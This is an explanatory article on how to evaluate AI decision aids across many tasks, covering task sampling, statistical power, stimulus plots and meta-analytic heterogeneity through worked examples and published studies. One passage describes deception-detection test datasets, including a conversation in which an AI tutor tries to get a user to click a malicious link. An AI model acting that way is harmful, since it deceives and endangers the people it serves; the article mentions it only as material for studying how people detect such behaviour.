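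If the office recruited 2,000 clerks instead of 200, the standard error for the five tested tasks would fall from 1.3 points to 0.4. The standard error for the task population would fall only from 4.7 to about 4.5, and it could not fall below √(100/5) = 4.47 with any number of clerks. Giving each clerk ten times as many cases would not help much either, because the task term would stay the same.

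Evaluators who ignore the task term are more likely to be misled about the population average when they test more clerks. Suppose the aid's true average effect across the task population is zero. Evaluators test 200 clerks on five randomly drawn tasks and use the 1.3-point standard error, which is correct only for the average across those five tasks. They would find a statistically significant gain or loss about 57% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 2,000 clerks, they would find one about 85% of the time.

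Errors this large occur in simulations. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson found that false positives could be at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate differences between materials. Allowing for those differences reduced the standardized effect by 67% with 64 participants and 16 materials, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 materials. In most of the real brain-imaging datasets they examined, the usual analysis inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. In the office, dividing by 1.3 instead of 4.7 would inflate the statistic by about 250%.

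Even a correct analysis will often miss a real effect when the study has few tasks. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in 2014 that when everyone responds to the same materials, recruiting more participants usually raises power only up to a maximum set by the materials, though many researchers assume there is no such limit.

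If the aid's true average effect across the task population is +3 points, then even with unlimited clerks, a study would have about an 8% chance of detecting it with five tasks and about a 55% chance with 50. An 80% chance, the usual target, would require about 90 tasks. With five tasks and unlimited clerks, the average effect would have to be around 17 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

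Judd and colleagues mention a review of lie detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. When two samples differ this much in size but vary about equally, adding to the smaller one usually increases power more. For example, going from 10 tasks to 20 will probably increase power more than going from 300 people to 310.

### When differences between tasks matter less

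The number of tasks matters less when an effect is similar on all of them. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, analyzed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were words. People recognized a word faster if a similar string had flashed up just before it. The average gain was 16 milliseconds, and its standard deviation across the 420 words was 4.5 milliseconds, so the effect ran in the same direction for nearly every word. In the office, by contrast, the standard deviation between tasks is more than three times the average effect.

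The main obstacle in the word experiment was noise in individual responses, which had a standard deviation of 149 milliseconds. When Brysbaert and Stevens drew smaller samples of 40 people and 40 words from the data, average power was only 41%. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments of this kind. They also warn that if there are too few words, adding more people cannot provide enough power, and vice versa.

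Brysbaert and Stevens found a related problem with effect sizes expressed in standard deviations. When they averaged each person's responses over 20 words, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations. When they averaged over all 420 words, it was 0.87, because averaging over more words removes more noise. The gain in milliseconds was about the same in both cases. A reader who compares standardized effects from two studies of decision aids could therefore conclude that one aid is better when its test was only longer.

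### Other things that vary

The AI can also add variation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the same input can produce different outputs, and that each person usually sees only one of them. If the AI generates fresh advice for each clerk, this randomness becomes part of the remaining variation and averages out over many clerks.

Evaluators may generate the advice once and store it so that the aid stays the same throughout the test. Every clerk who sees a given case then gets the same advice, so a lucky answer from the AI helps all of them, and adding more clerks won't average out the luck. Evaluators can avoid this by storing several answers to each case and giving each clerk one at random.

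Evaluators who also want to generalize across versions of an aid, or across ways of displaying its advice, need to sample those too. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied leaderboards that rank AI models working through different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions. Nine of the 22 benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds each. On these nine, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because some models work better with some scaffolds than with others.

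Varying the tasks can help more than adding more of them. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of rankings across varied tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are for AI models working without a human, so they don't show how much the display of advice matters to clerks. But the same reasoning applies to displays, because an office that tests one display on 200 tasks still has a sample of one display.

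### Spreading people over more tasks

The office can reduce the task term without giving its clerks more work. Suppose it uses 50 tasks and gives each of the 200 clerks five of them, so that 20 clerks do each task. There are still 1,000 measured effects, but the task deviations are now averaged over 50 tasks. The variance is 0.18 + 100/50 + 1.60 = 3.78, and the standard error for the task population falls from 4.7 to 1.9 points.

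Clark suggested going further by giving each person a different random sample of materials. The ordinary analysis is then correct, because differences between materials show up as differences between people. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people each respond to 15 items. The study needs only 15 items if everyone gets the same set, but 450 if everyone gets different ones. If 450 items are impractical, three groups of ten people could each get their own set of 15, for a total of 45.

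This approach costs more to set up, since each new task needs its own cases, right answers and scoring rule. It also leaves little data on any one task:

| Study | Standard error, average of tested tasks | Standard error, average of task population | Standard error, effect on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 clerks, all doing the same 5 tasks | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 clerks, all doing the same 5 tasks | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
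| 200 clerks, each doing 5 of 50 tasks | 1.3 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

In the five-task study, a measured effect of −15 points on forged invoices has a 95% interval from about −21 to −9, so the aid clearly harms decisions on that task. In the 50-task study, the same result would have an interval from about −34 to +4. Even if the aid added exactly 3 points on every task, about one of the 50 would have a measured effect of −15 or worse by chance. Partial pooling, which combines each task's result with the average of the others, can reduce this noise but cannot make up for having less data on each task.

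### The case for plotting each effect

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) disagrees with the usual aim of sampling materials. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), an article about the proposal, Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose materials to make sure an effect has the cause they think it has, rather than to make the tested materials resemble the untested ones. Five to ten materials can then be more than enough in many situations. The most important things are how researchers choose the materials and whether the results agree.

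Their method for choosing materials, Mix-and-Match, is a systematic form of stratified sampling that other researchers can reproduce. To analyze the results, they propose a stimulus plot, which shows the effect of each material, sorted by size. The plot also shows how far apart the effects would be by chance if the true effect were the same for all materials. Some spread is expected even then, just as five people who each toss 20 coins will rarely all get exactly 10 heads.

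The same comparison for the office, with 200 clerks doing all five tasks, looks like this:

| Position in order of size | Expected if the aid added 3 points on every task | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | +6.3 | +10 |
| Second | +4.4 | +10 |
| Third | +3.0 | +5 |
| Fourth | +1.6 | +5 |
| Lowest | −0.3 | −15 |

The four gains are somewhat higher than expected, but the loss on forged invoices is almost 15 points below the lowest value that chance would typically produce.

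Simonsohn demonstrates the method on a 2022 experiment that used 20 pairs of short stories, called vignettes, to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. In one pair, a man either brings illegal drugs to a party and takes them, or arrives determined not to take any but gives in when a friend offers him some. The original paper reported only the averages over all 20 vignettes, 2.55 and 3.20, and the difference was highly significant.

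In the reanalysis, 11 of the 20 vignettes showed a significant effect on their own. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or accidentally while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the deliberate injury to get him help, rather than to punish him. The smallest effect, which went slightly in the opposite direction, came from a story about a woman who surprised her husband with opera tickets. She had either kept them secret for months or forgotten to put them on the calendar. Perhaps neither version seemed immoral. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation and suggests testing them in further studies.

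Significant results in 11 of the 20 vignettes do not by themselves show that the vignettes had different effects. If all 20 had the same true effect and each had a 55% chance of producing a significant result, the expected number of significant results would be 11. The expected spread in the plot is a better guide than the count because it accounts for how much data each vignette has.

Simonsohn's other example shows that an average effect near zero can hide large differences between partners. In a 2023 experiment, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, they chose Black partners about equally often in expansive and constricted poses (23% and 22%), and the original paper concluded that pose had no influence on these choices. But pose made a significant difference for about half of the partners, far more than the one in twenty expected by chance. One man was chosen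 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one. The photographs might explain the differences, but Simonsohn and his colleagues could not obtain them.

### When to rely on the average

Simonsohn's objections are strongest when the tasks are not drawn at random. The 4.7-point standard error is calculated as if the five tasks were a random sample, so it does not account for bias from hand-picking them. Simonsohn says that earlier methodological papers included little or no discussion of how researchers should choose materials.

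He also objects that mixed models usually assume effects are spread symmetrically around their average. The office's four moderate gains and one large loss hardly fit that assumption. With 50 randomly drawn tasks, the asymmetry would matter little for the average, because averages of many values tend to follow a bell curve even when the values do not. With five tasks, the interval from −10 to +16 is only approximate.

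People who favor sampling many tasks can reply that a plot shows results only for the tasks tested. Similar gains on five carefully chosen tasks would suggest that the aid works for the expected reason, but wouldn't show how much it helps on the office's other 195. A plot of 50 tasks with 20 clerks each would also be mostly noise, and it is easy to invent explanations for whichever results are extreme.

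The disagreement is partly about purpose. Psychologists who test a theory want to know why an effect occurs, and a poorly chosen story can produce the effect for the wrong reason. An office that randomly assigns an aid on each task already knows that the aid, together with the way the office uses it, caused the difference. It needs Simonsohn's approach to find out why the aid helped on claims and did harm on invoices. Perhaps clerks saw the AI's verdict before they read the invoice but after they read the claim. Plotting the five effects would prompt someone to check whether this happened.

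The average for the task population, with its full uncertainty, is the right figure when the office must make one decision about many tasks, such as whether to buy the aid for all clerical work. It is also needed for any general claim, such as "the aid improves clerical decisions". If the office can switch the aid on or off for each task, the effect on each task matters more.

An office can often report both the average effect and each task's effect from the same data, since a mixed model estimates both. If a study covers many tasks with little data on each, the office can then retest a few of them with more clerks. For example, it might test 50 tasks with 20 clerks each, then retest the five with the worst results using 200 clerks each. The retest would reduce the standard error for each of those tasks from 9 points to about 3. The office should use only the new data to estimate their effects,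 because some of the five will have looked bad by chance.

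## What experiments covering several tasks have found

Experiments on several tasks often collect little data on each task. Researchers may also include a task because they expect the aid to do well or badly on it, and this choice affects what the result can show.

### Two kinds of help with the same questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets and compared online workers' answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. They left one dataset of short factual questions out of the main analysis because the AI answered 98% of them correctly. From the other eight, they picked 191 questions on which the AI was least confident and used them to test two kinds of help.

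The first kind showed people the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. With the second, the AI split each question into subtasks, answered them, and asked people for help with the ones it was unsure about. It then combined the results into a final answer.

Xu and colleagues used 69 of the 191 questions to set confidence thresholds, so their results come from the other 122. Three people answered each question in each condition. Individual answers were right 28.4% of the time without help, 38.3% with the top two answers and 26.3% with subtasks. The AI alone got 37.7% right.

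The next table counts a question as right if most of its three answers were right:

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | With top two answers | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
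| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report that subtasks added 25 percentage points on QuALITY (four more right answers out of 16), 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two out of 11) and 10 on FACTS Search (two out of 20). Chance could easily explain any one of these gains.

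The losses on the deception datasets are harder to dismiss as chance. Xu and colleagues give the change as 0 points in their introduction, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell to 0%. People working alone got nine of the 17 questions right, and the subtask method got none. If the method made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons.

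In these three datasets, people read a conversation and judge whether the AI assistant in it is behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this question into ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and deterring cats, and none about the tutor's behavior. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly whether the assistants were suspicious, it judged 14 of the 17 conversations correctly, so the failure came from how the method split the questions.

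The subtask method also differs from a decision aid because the AI gives the final answer. On QuALITY, the AI passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, and the method got 10 of 16 questions right, as many as the AI alone. The 25-point gain there probably comes mostly from replacing people's answers with the AI's.

The average effect depends on whether one measures individual answers or majority votes. The top two answers added 9.9 points to the accuracy of individual answers but only 3.3 points to the accuracy of majority votes, which already correct some individual mistakes. On FACTS Search, individual accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7%, but the number of questions that the majority got right fell from nine to six.

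The average effect also depends on how the results are weighted. Subtasks lowered the accuracy of majority votes by 5.7 points if every question counts equally and by 20.6 points if every dataset does. The second figure is larger because the worst losses were in the smallest datasets. Counting every question equally gives BIG-Bench 38% of the weight, partly because the researchers sampled 20% of its questions but only 10% of those in the other datasets.

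The top two answers helped most when the AI's main answer was right. On those 46 questions, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions that the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance, and people did adopt one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. But the two gains differ by about 12 points, and their reported intervals imply that this difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points.

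The 9.9-point gain is an average across tasks, but it covers only questions on which this model was unsure. The AI got 37.7% of those questions right, compared with 68.9% of all the test questions, so its advice was worse than usual. The people working "alone" could also search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely. The experiment provides little evidence about any single dataset, apart from clear evidence against using these subtasks to detect deception.

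### Eighteen gains and one loss

A better-known experiment found many gains and one loss, which the researchers had set out to find. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The trial used the version of GPT-4 available that April, so its results are historical. The researchers randomly gave each consultant one of two assignments. They also randomized whether the consultant had no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short guide to writing prompts.

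In the first assignment, 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Human graders scored the work from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the guide. Consultants with AI did better on each of the 18 tasks and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

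In the second assignment, 373 consultants studied a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders, then recommended the brand with the most potential for growth. Without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and with the guide as well it was 60.0%. The average loss was 19 percentage points. (The paper's abstract says that consultants with AI were 19% less likely to be right, but relative to 84.5% the fall is about 23%.)

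*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's D3 Institute, 2026) reports that in one case, GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews. Consultants using GPT-4 tended to trust its analysis, and they spent 18% to 30% less time on the case than consultants without AI.

If GPT-4 always favored the wrong brand, the calculation used earlier for the film questions implies that its advice misled about 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right, or about 29% among those who also had the guide. The guide may have made consultants more willing to rely on the AI, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

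Whether AI appeared to help or hurt on this task depended on how the recommendations were scored. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The average rating was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 alone, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the guide. Consultants with AI received higher ratings even when they recommended the wrong brand.

### What one chosen task can show

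Dell'Acqua and colleagues wanted the brand case to be one that consultants would handle well and the AI would not. They tested and revised both assignments before the experiment to make sure the AI could do the 18 shoe tasks but would struggle with the brand case.

Choosing the case this way does not weaken the finding that AI can make skilled professionals worse at realistic work. The 19-point loss is a fixed-task effect that was measured well, with 373 people, but it comes from a single case of its kind.

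The experiment provides no evidence about how often such losses occur. The researchers would have built the same case, and so found the same 19-point loss, whether the crucial fact was hidden in interview notes in 1% of a firm's cases or in 40%. Likewise, someone who tested the invented office's aid only on forged invoices would find a 15-point loss no matter how few invoices the office checked.

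One chosen task also gives little evidence about why the aid is harmful on some tasks. The brand case differs from the shoe tasks in its topic, materials, scoring and how well the AI did in the pretests. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what the AI can do a "jagged frontier", with tasks that seem equally hard to people falling on either side. To test whether firms could predict which side a task is on, researchers would have to classify many new tasks before measuring the aid's effect on each.

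The 18 gains have a similar limitation. All 18 tasks belong to one project, launching a shoe, so if that project suits GPT-4, all 18 gains will be larger. Most of the tasks also involve producing ideas or text rather than making a decision. The gains show that GPT-4 improved graded work on one project, but the tasks are not a sample of 18 drawn from all consulting work.

The size of those gains also depended on the graders. The main scores rose by 30% with GPT-4 and 34% with the guide. When design students with footwear experience rated the creativity of the ideas from the first task, the gains were 12% and 14%.

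The results of the two assignments cannot be averaged into one effect for consulting, because one is a grade from 1 to 10, the other is the share of right answers, and the experiment doesn't show how often each kind of work occurs. The effects may also have changed since 2023. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above on particular tests within one or two years. If a newer model found the clue in the interviews, following its advice would help consultants with the same case.

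### One question that changed the ranking

A single unusual question can determine which of two aids looks better. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), 991 people made six forecasts in November 2023 about the end of that year. Some had an assistant instructed to follow the methods of highly accurate forecasters, while others had one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both assistants used GPT-4 Turbo. The control group had an older, weaker model that would not make forecasts, so no group worked without AI.

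To make the questions comparable, the researchers divided each person's error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. Lower numbers are better:

| Forecast | Weaker model | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
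| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on a preprint site | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The careful assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the difference was statistically significant.

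Many people seem to have misunderstood the bitcoin question, perhaps because they confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Their forecasts were far too low. The biased assistant led people to make much higher forecasts, which happened to be closer to the truth.

Schoenegger and colleagues consider the results without this question plausible, but they decided to remove it only after seeing the data. One argument for removing it is that a forecasting aid should not get credit for accidentally correcting a mistake about units. But people also misread questions at work, and an aid that leads them to the right order of magnitude has helped them, so there is also a case for keeping it.

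Even without the bitcoin question, the study cannot show which assistant is better for forecasting in general. The researchers' intervals describe these particular questions. Treating the questions as a random sample, with the simple method from the office example, gives much wider intervals:

| Comparison | Difference in average error | Interval for these questions | Interval for similar questions |
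|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assistant's lead, all six questions | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | −0.34 to 0.42 |
| Careful assistant's lead, without bitcoin | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.39 |

Each assistant did better than the other on three of the six questions. The evidence that they beat the weaker model is stronger. Across similar questions, the interval for the advantage over that model is about 0.02 to 0.40 for the careful assistant and about −0.02 to 0.51 for the biased one. The six questions could count as six tasks or as six cases of a single forecasting task. Either way, recruiting more forecasters would not have made up for having only six questions.

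When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the careful one came closer to the truth on all six questions. People using the biased assistant still did better on three of them, so the assistants' own forecasts would not have predicted these results.

### Ten wins out of ten

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares AI advice with a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

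The researchers did not run a new experiment. They took ten datasets from earlier studies, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, and calculated what the tree would have produced for every possible pair of people. The AI systems were mostly older and simpler than today's, including basic statistical models and GPT-3.5. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten datasets:

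| Dataset | Cases | Tree's lead over AI advice, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 319 | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,983 | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| Skin cancer, first study | 24 | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| Skin cancer, second study | 196 | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 |
| News headlines | 40 | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 504 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
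| Sentiment of book reviews | 50 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 504 | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 50 | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 |

Berger and colleagues report an overall lead of 4.45 points for the tree, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.3. If each dataset counts equally, the average lead is 3.4 points. Weighting the datasets by their number of cases gives 4.5, which suggests the reported figure gives large datasets more weight. More than half of the cases come from the rearrest study, where the tree had one of its largest leads.

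The tree works better because a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. The second person's decision replaces g and l, the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice. When people saw AI advice that contradicted them, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. In the tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 53% where it was wrong.

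The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%. AI advice therefore added roughly 0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13 = 4.5 points to people's accuracy, and the tree added 0.71 × 21 − 0.53 × 13 = 8.0. With the tree, people accepted more of the AI's errors but gained more from following the AI when it was right.

In the invented office, if the clerks and the AI all make errors independently, the tree would get 86.8% of insurance claims right, compared with 80% for clerks with the aid. It would get 80% of forged invoices right, the same as a clerk working alone, compared with 65% for clerks with the aid. The real gain would probably be smaller, because clerks will often misjudge the same invoices.

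The tree also needs more labor, because a second person had to decide 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People with AI advice got no second opinion in the comparison, so some of the tree's lead may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. An experiment could test this by giving people with AI advice a second opinion too.

### How much a clean sweep proves

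Ten wins out of ten might seem to show that the tree beats AI advice on nearly every task. Suppose instead that AI advice is better on a share q of all tasks. If researchers draw ten tasks at random and measure each without error, the chance that the tree wins all ten is (1 − q)^10. The largest q that would still produce a clean sweep at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − q)^10 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

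At 95% confidence, AI advice could therefore still be better on up to 26% of tasks. The limit falls slowly as the number of tasks grows:

| Tasks, all with the same winner | Share of all tasks that could still go the other way |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about ten tasks, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tasks. It covers only the direction of the effect, so the losses on tasks that go the other way could be tiny or very large.

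Winning all ten comparisons is still strong evidence that the tree is better on most tasks. If each method were better on half of them, the tree would win ten random comparisons only about once in a thousand attempts. But a sample of ten can miss the tasks where an aid does harm. In the office with 200 kinds of decision, about 10% of random samples of ten would include none of the 40 harmful fraud checks.

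The 26% limit is too low because the ten datasets in the table are not ten separate tasks. Two concern skin cancer, two use the same colonoscopy videos and two concern the sentiment of reviews. Counting each pair once leaves seven tasks and raises the limit to 35%. The measurements also contain error, and four of the ten intervals include zero. In the extreme case where AI advice was actually better on all four of those datasets, it could be better on up to about 70% of tasks.

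Berger and colleagues also did not draw the datasets at random. They needed studies that had already recorded people's judgments of the same cases with and without AI, and such studies may be more likely to use tasks with two possible answers, one of them known to be correct. No formula can correct for that without information about tasks that researchers have not studied.

Changing how the AI presents its advice can reverse the result, even on a task where the tree won. Berger and colleagues made 16 further comparisons in which people saw explanations or other information about the AI. The tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three cases where it was worse involved detecting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. On this task, the tree beat plain advice by 6.7 points but lost by 6.0 points when people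 also saw how accurate the AI was.

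## Using pooled evidence to predict the effect on one task

An office can't run a trial on every task before it starts using an aid, but it can look at others' trials and any it has run on its own tasks. How much it can learn from these trials about a new task depends on how widely the aid's effect varies across tasks.

### Putting different studies on one scale

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, which Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026, AI agents search for experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers. The agents went through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers, which supplied 1,955 effect sizes. All of the experiments used generative AI, so they don't cover simple formulas like the one in the Dane County bail trial.

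Some of these experiments measured accuracy and others speed or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues use a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of people's scores

They also apply a small correction for studies with few participants and reverse the sign of the effect where a lower score is better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

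Suppose the standard deviation of the office's clerks' accuracy on insurance claims is 10 percentage points. The aid's 10-point gain is then a g of 1. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same gain would be a g of 0.5. A shorter test would also lower g, as in the word-recognition experiment. Converting a g back into percentage points therefore requires knowing how much people's scores varied on that task.

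The next table compares *AutoAnalysis* with Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly traditional | Generative |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
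| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The last figure for *AutoAnalysis* uses only the 171 effect sizes for which the AI was also measured alone. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, and chance could explain the differences between their averages. In both, AI improved people's performance on average, but people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Since *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

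The average gain of 0.53 may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. However, a standard method for filling in missing studies added none. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI system checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, but that result is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers.

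### A precise average of very different effects

The interval from 0.45 to 0.61 is a range for the average effect. It doesn't mean that most experiments found an effect of that size, or that the next one will. The estimate of the average becomes more precise as studies accumulate, even if their results vary just as much as before.

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates this with two sets of trials. One contains eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, and their results differ no more than chance would explain. The other contains 80 invented trials whose results vary widely in size and direction. The two sets have the same average effect. They also have the same standard error, because the larger number of trials in the second set offsets the wider variation in their results. A doctor who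 saw only the average and its confidence interval couldn't tell a treatment with consistent effects from one that helps some groups of patients and harms others.

### What I-squared measures

Meta-analyses usually describe disagreement between studies with a percentage called I-squared, or I². If τ² is the variance of the true effects and s² is the variance that chance adds to a typical result, then

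I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In *AutoAnalysis*, I² for the gain over people working alone is 92.9%, so about 93% of the variation in the results comes from real differences between effects rather than from chance.

Many readers take a high I² to mean that effects vary a lot. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, explain that this is a mistake, because I² only compares the real variation with the variation due to chance. It rises as studies get larger, even if the true effects stay the same. In the office, the variance between the five tasks is about 99.5 however many clerks take part:

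| Clerks doing each task | Variance due to chance | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 55% |
| 200 | 8 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 99% |

If every effect and every error in the office were a tenth as large, I² would be the same, even though the aid would change accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task.

I² also depends on how researchers estimate the two variances. Higgins and López-López applied several methods to the same 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47.4% to 94.2%. In *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis*, Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting τ alongside I². τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and is in the same units as the effects. They also recommend prediction intervals, because an interval that includes both benefit and harm should lead to a different decision from one in which every effect is trivial.

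### The range for a new effect

A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula, which Higgins and colleagues proposed:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 2 when there are many studies. Adding studies shrinks SE but not τ, so the interval stays wide if the true effects differ.

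The *AutoAnalysis* paper reports I² but not τ. Working backward from I² gives τ² = s² × 0.929 / 0.071, so the answer depends on the value of s². With separate groups of people working with and without AI, s² is roughly 2 divided by the number of people in each group. The following figures are illustrations, and the last column assumes that true effects follow a bell curve:

| People in each group of a typical study | s² | τ | 95% prediction interval for g | Chance that a new effect is negative |
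|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.81 | −1.1 to 2.1 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.14 | −1.7 to 2.8 | 32% |

The middle row seems reasonable. The reported confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.041 for an average over 451 experiments. If each experiment supplied one result and all results counted equally, their standard deviation would be 0.041 × √451, or about 0.87. Subtracting a variance of 0.05 for chance leaves a τ of about 0.84, close to the 0.81 in the table.

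The 2024 meta-analysis reports a τ² of 0.40 for the gain over people working alone, so τ is about 0.63. The prediction interval is about −0.6 to 1.9, and a new effect has a 16% chance of being negative. Effects varied even more when people with AI were compared with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The average effect in this comparison was negative, but people with AI beat both in 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

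These intervals reflect differences in participants, AI systems and measures of performance as well as tasks, so they don't show how much one aid's effect varies between tasks. In the 2024 data, nearly half of the true variance was between results from the same experiment, and those results might differ only in the version of the aid or the way researchers scored the work. If each experiment used a single task, differences between tasks could account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.46, and part of that would come from differences in participants and AI systems. An office that keeps the same clerks and the same aid can therefore expect less variation than the published intervals suggest, but these data don't show how much less.

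Prediction intervals are also unreliable when they come from few studies. For the office's five tasks, which have an average effect of +3 points, the prediction interval runs from −32 to +38, while the interval for the average runs from −10 to +16. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all of the true effects, but some cover far fewer. They add that, with few studies, the usual formula covers less than 95% of true effects even on average.

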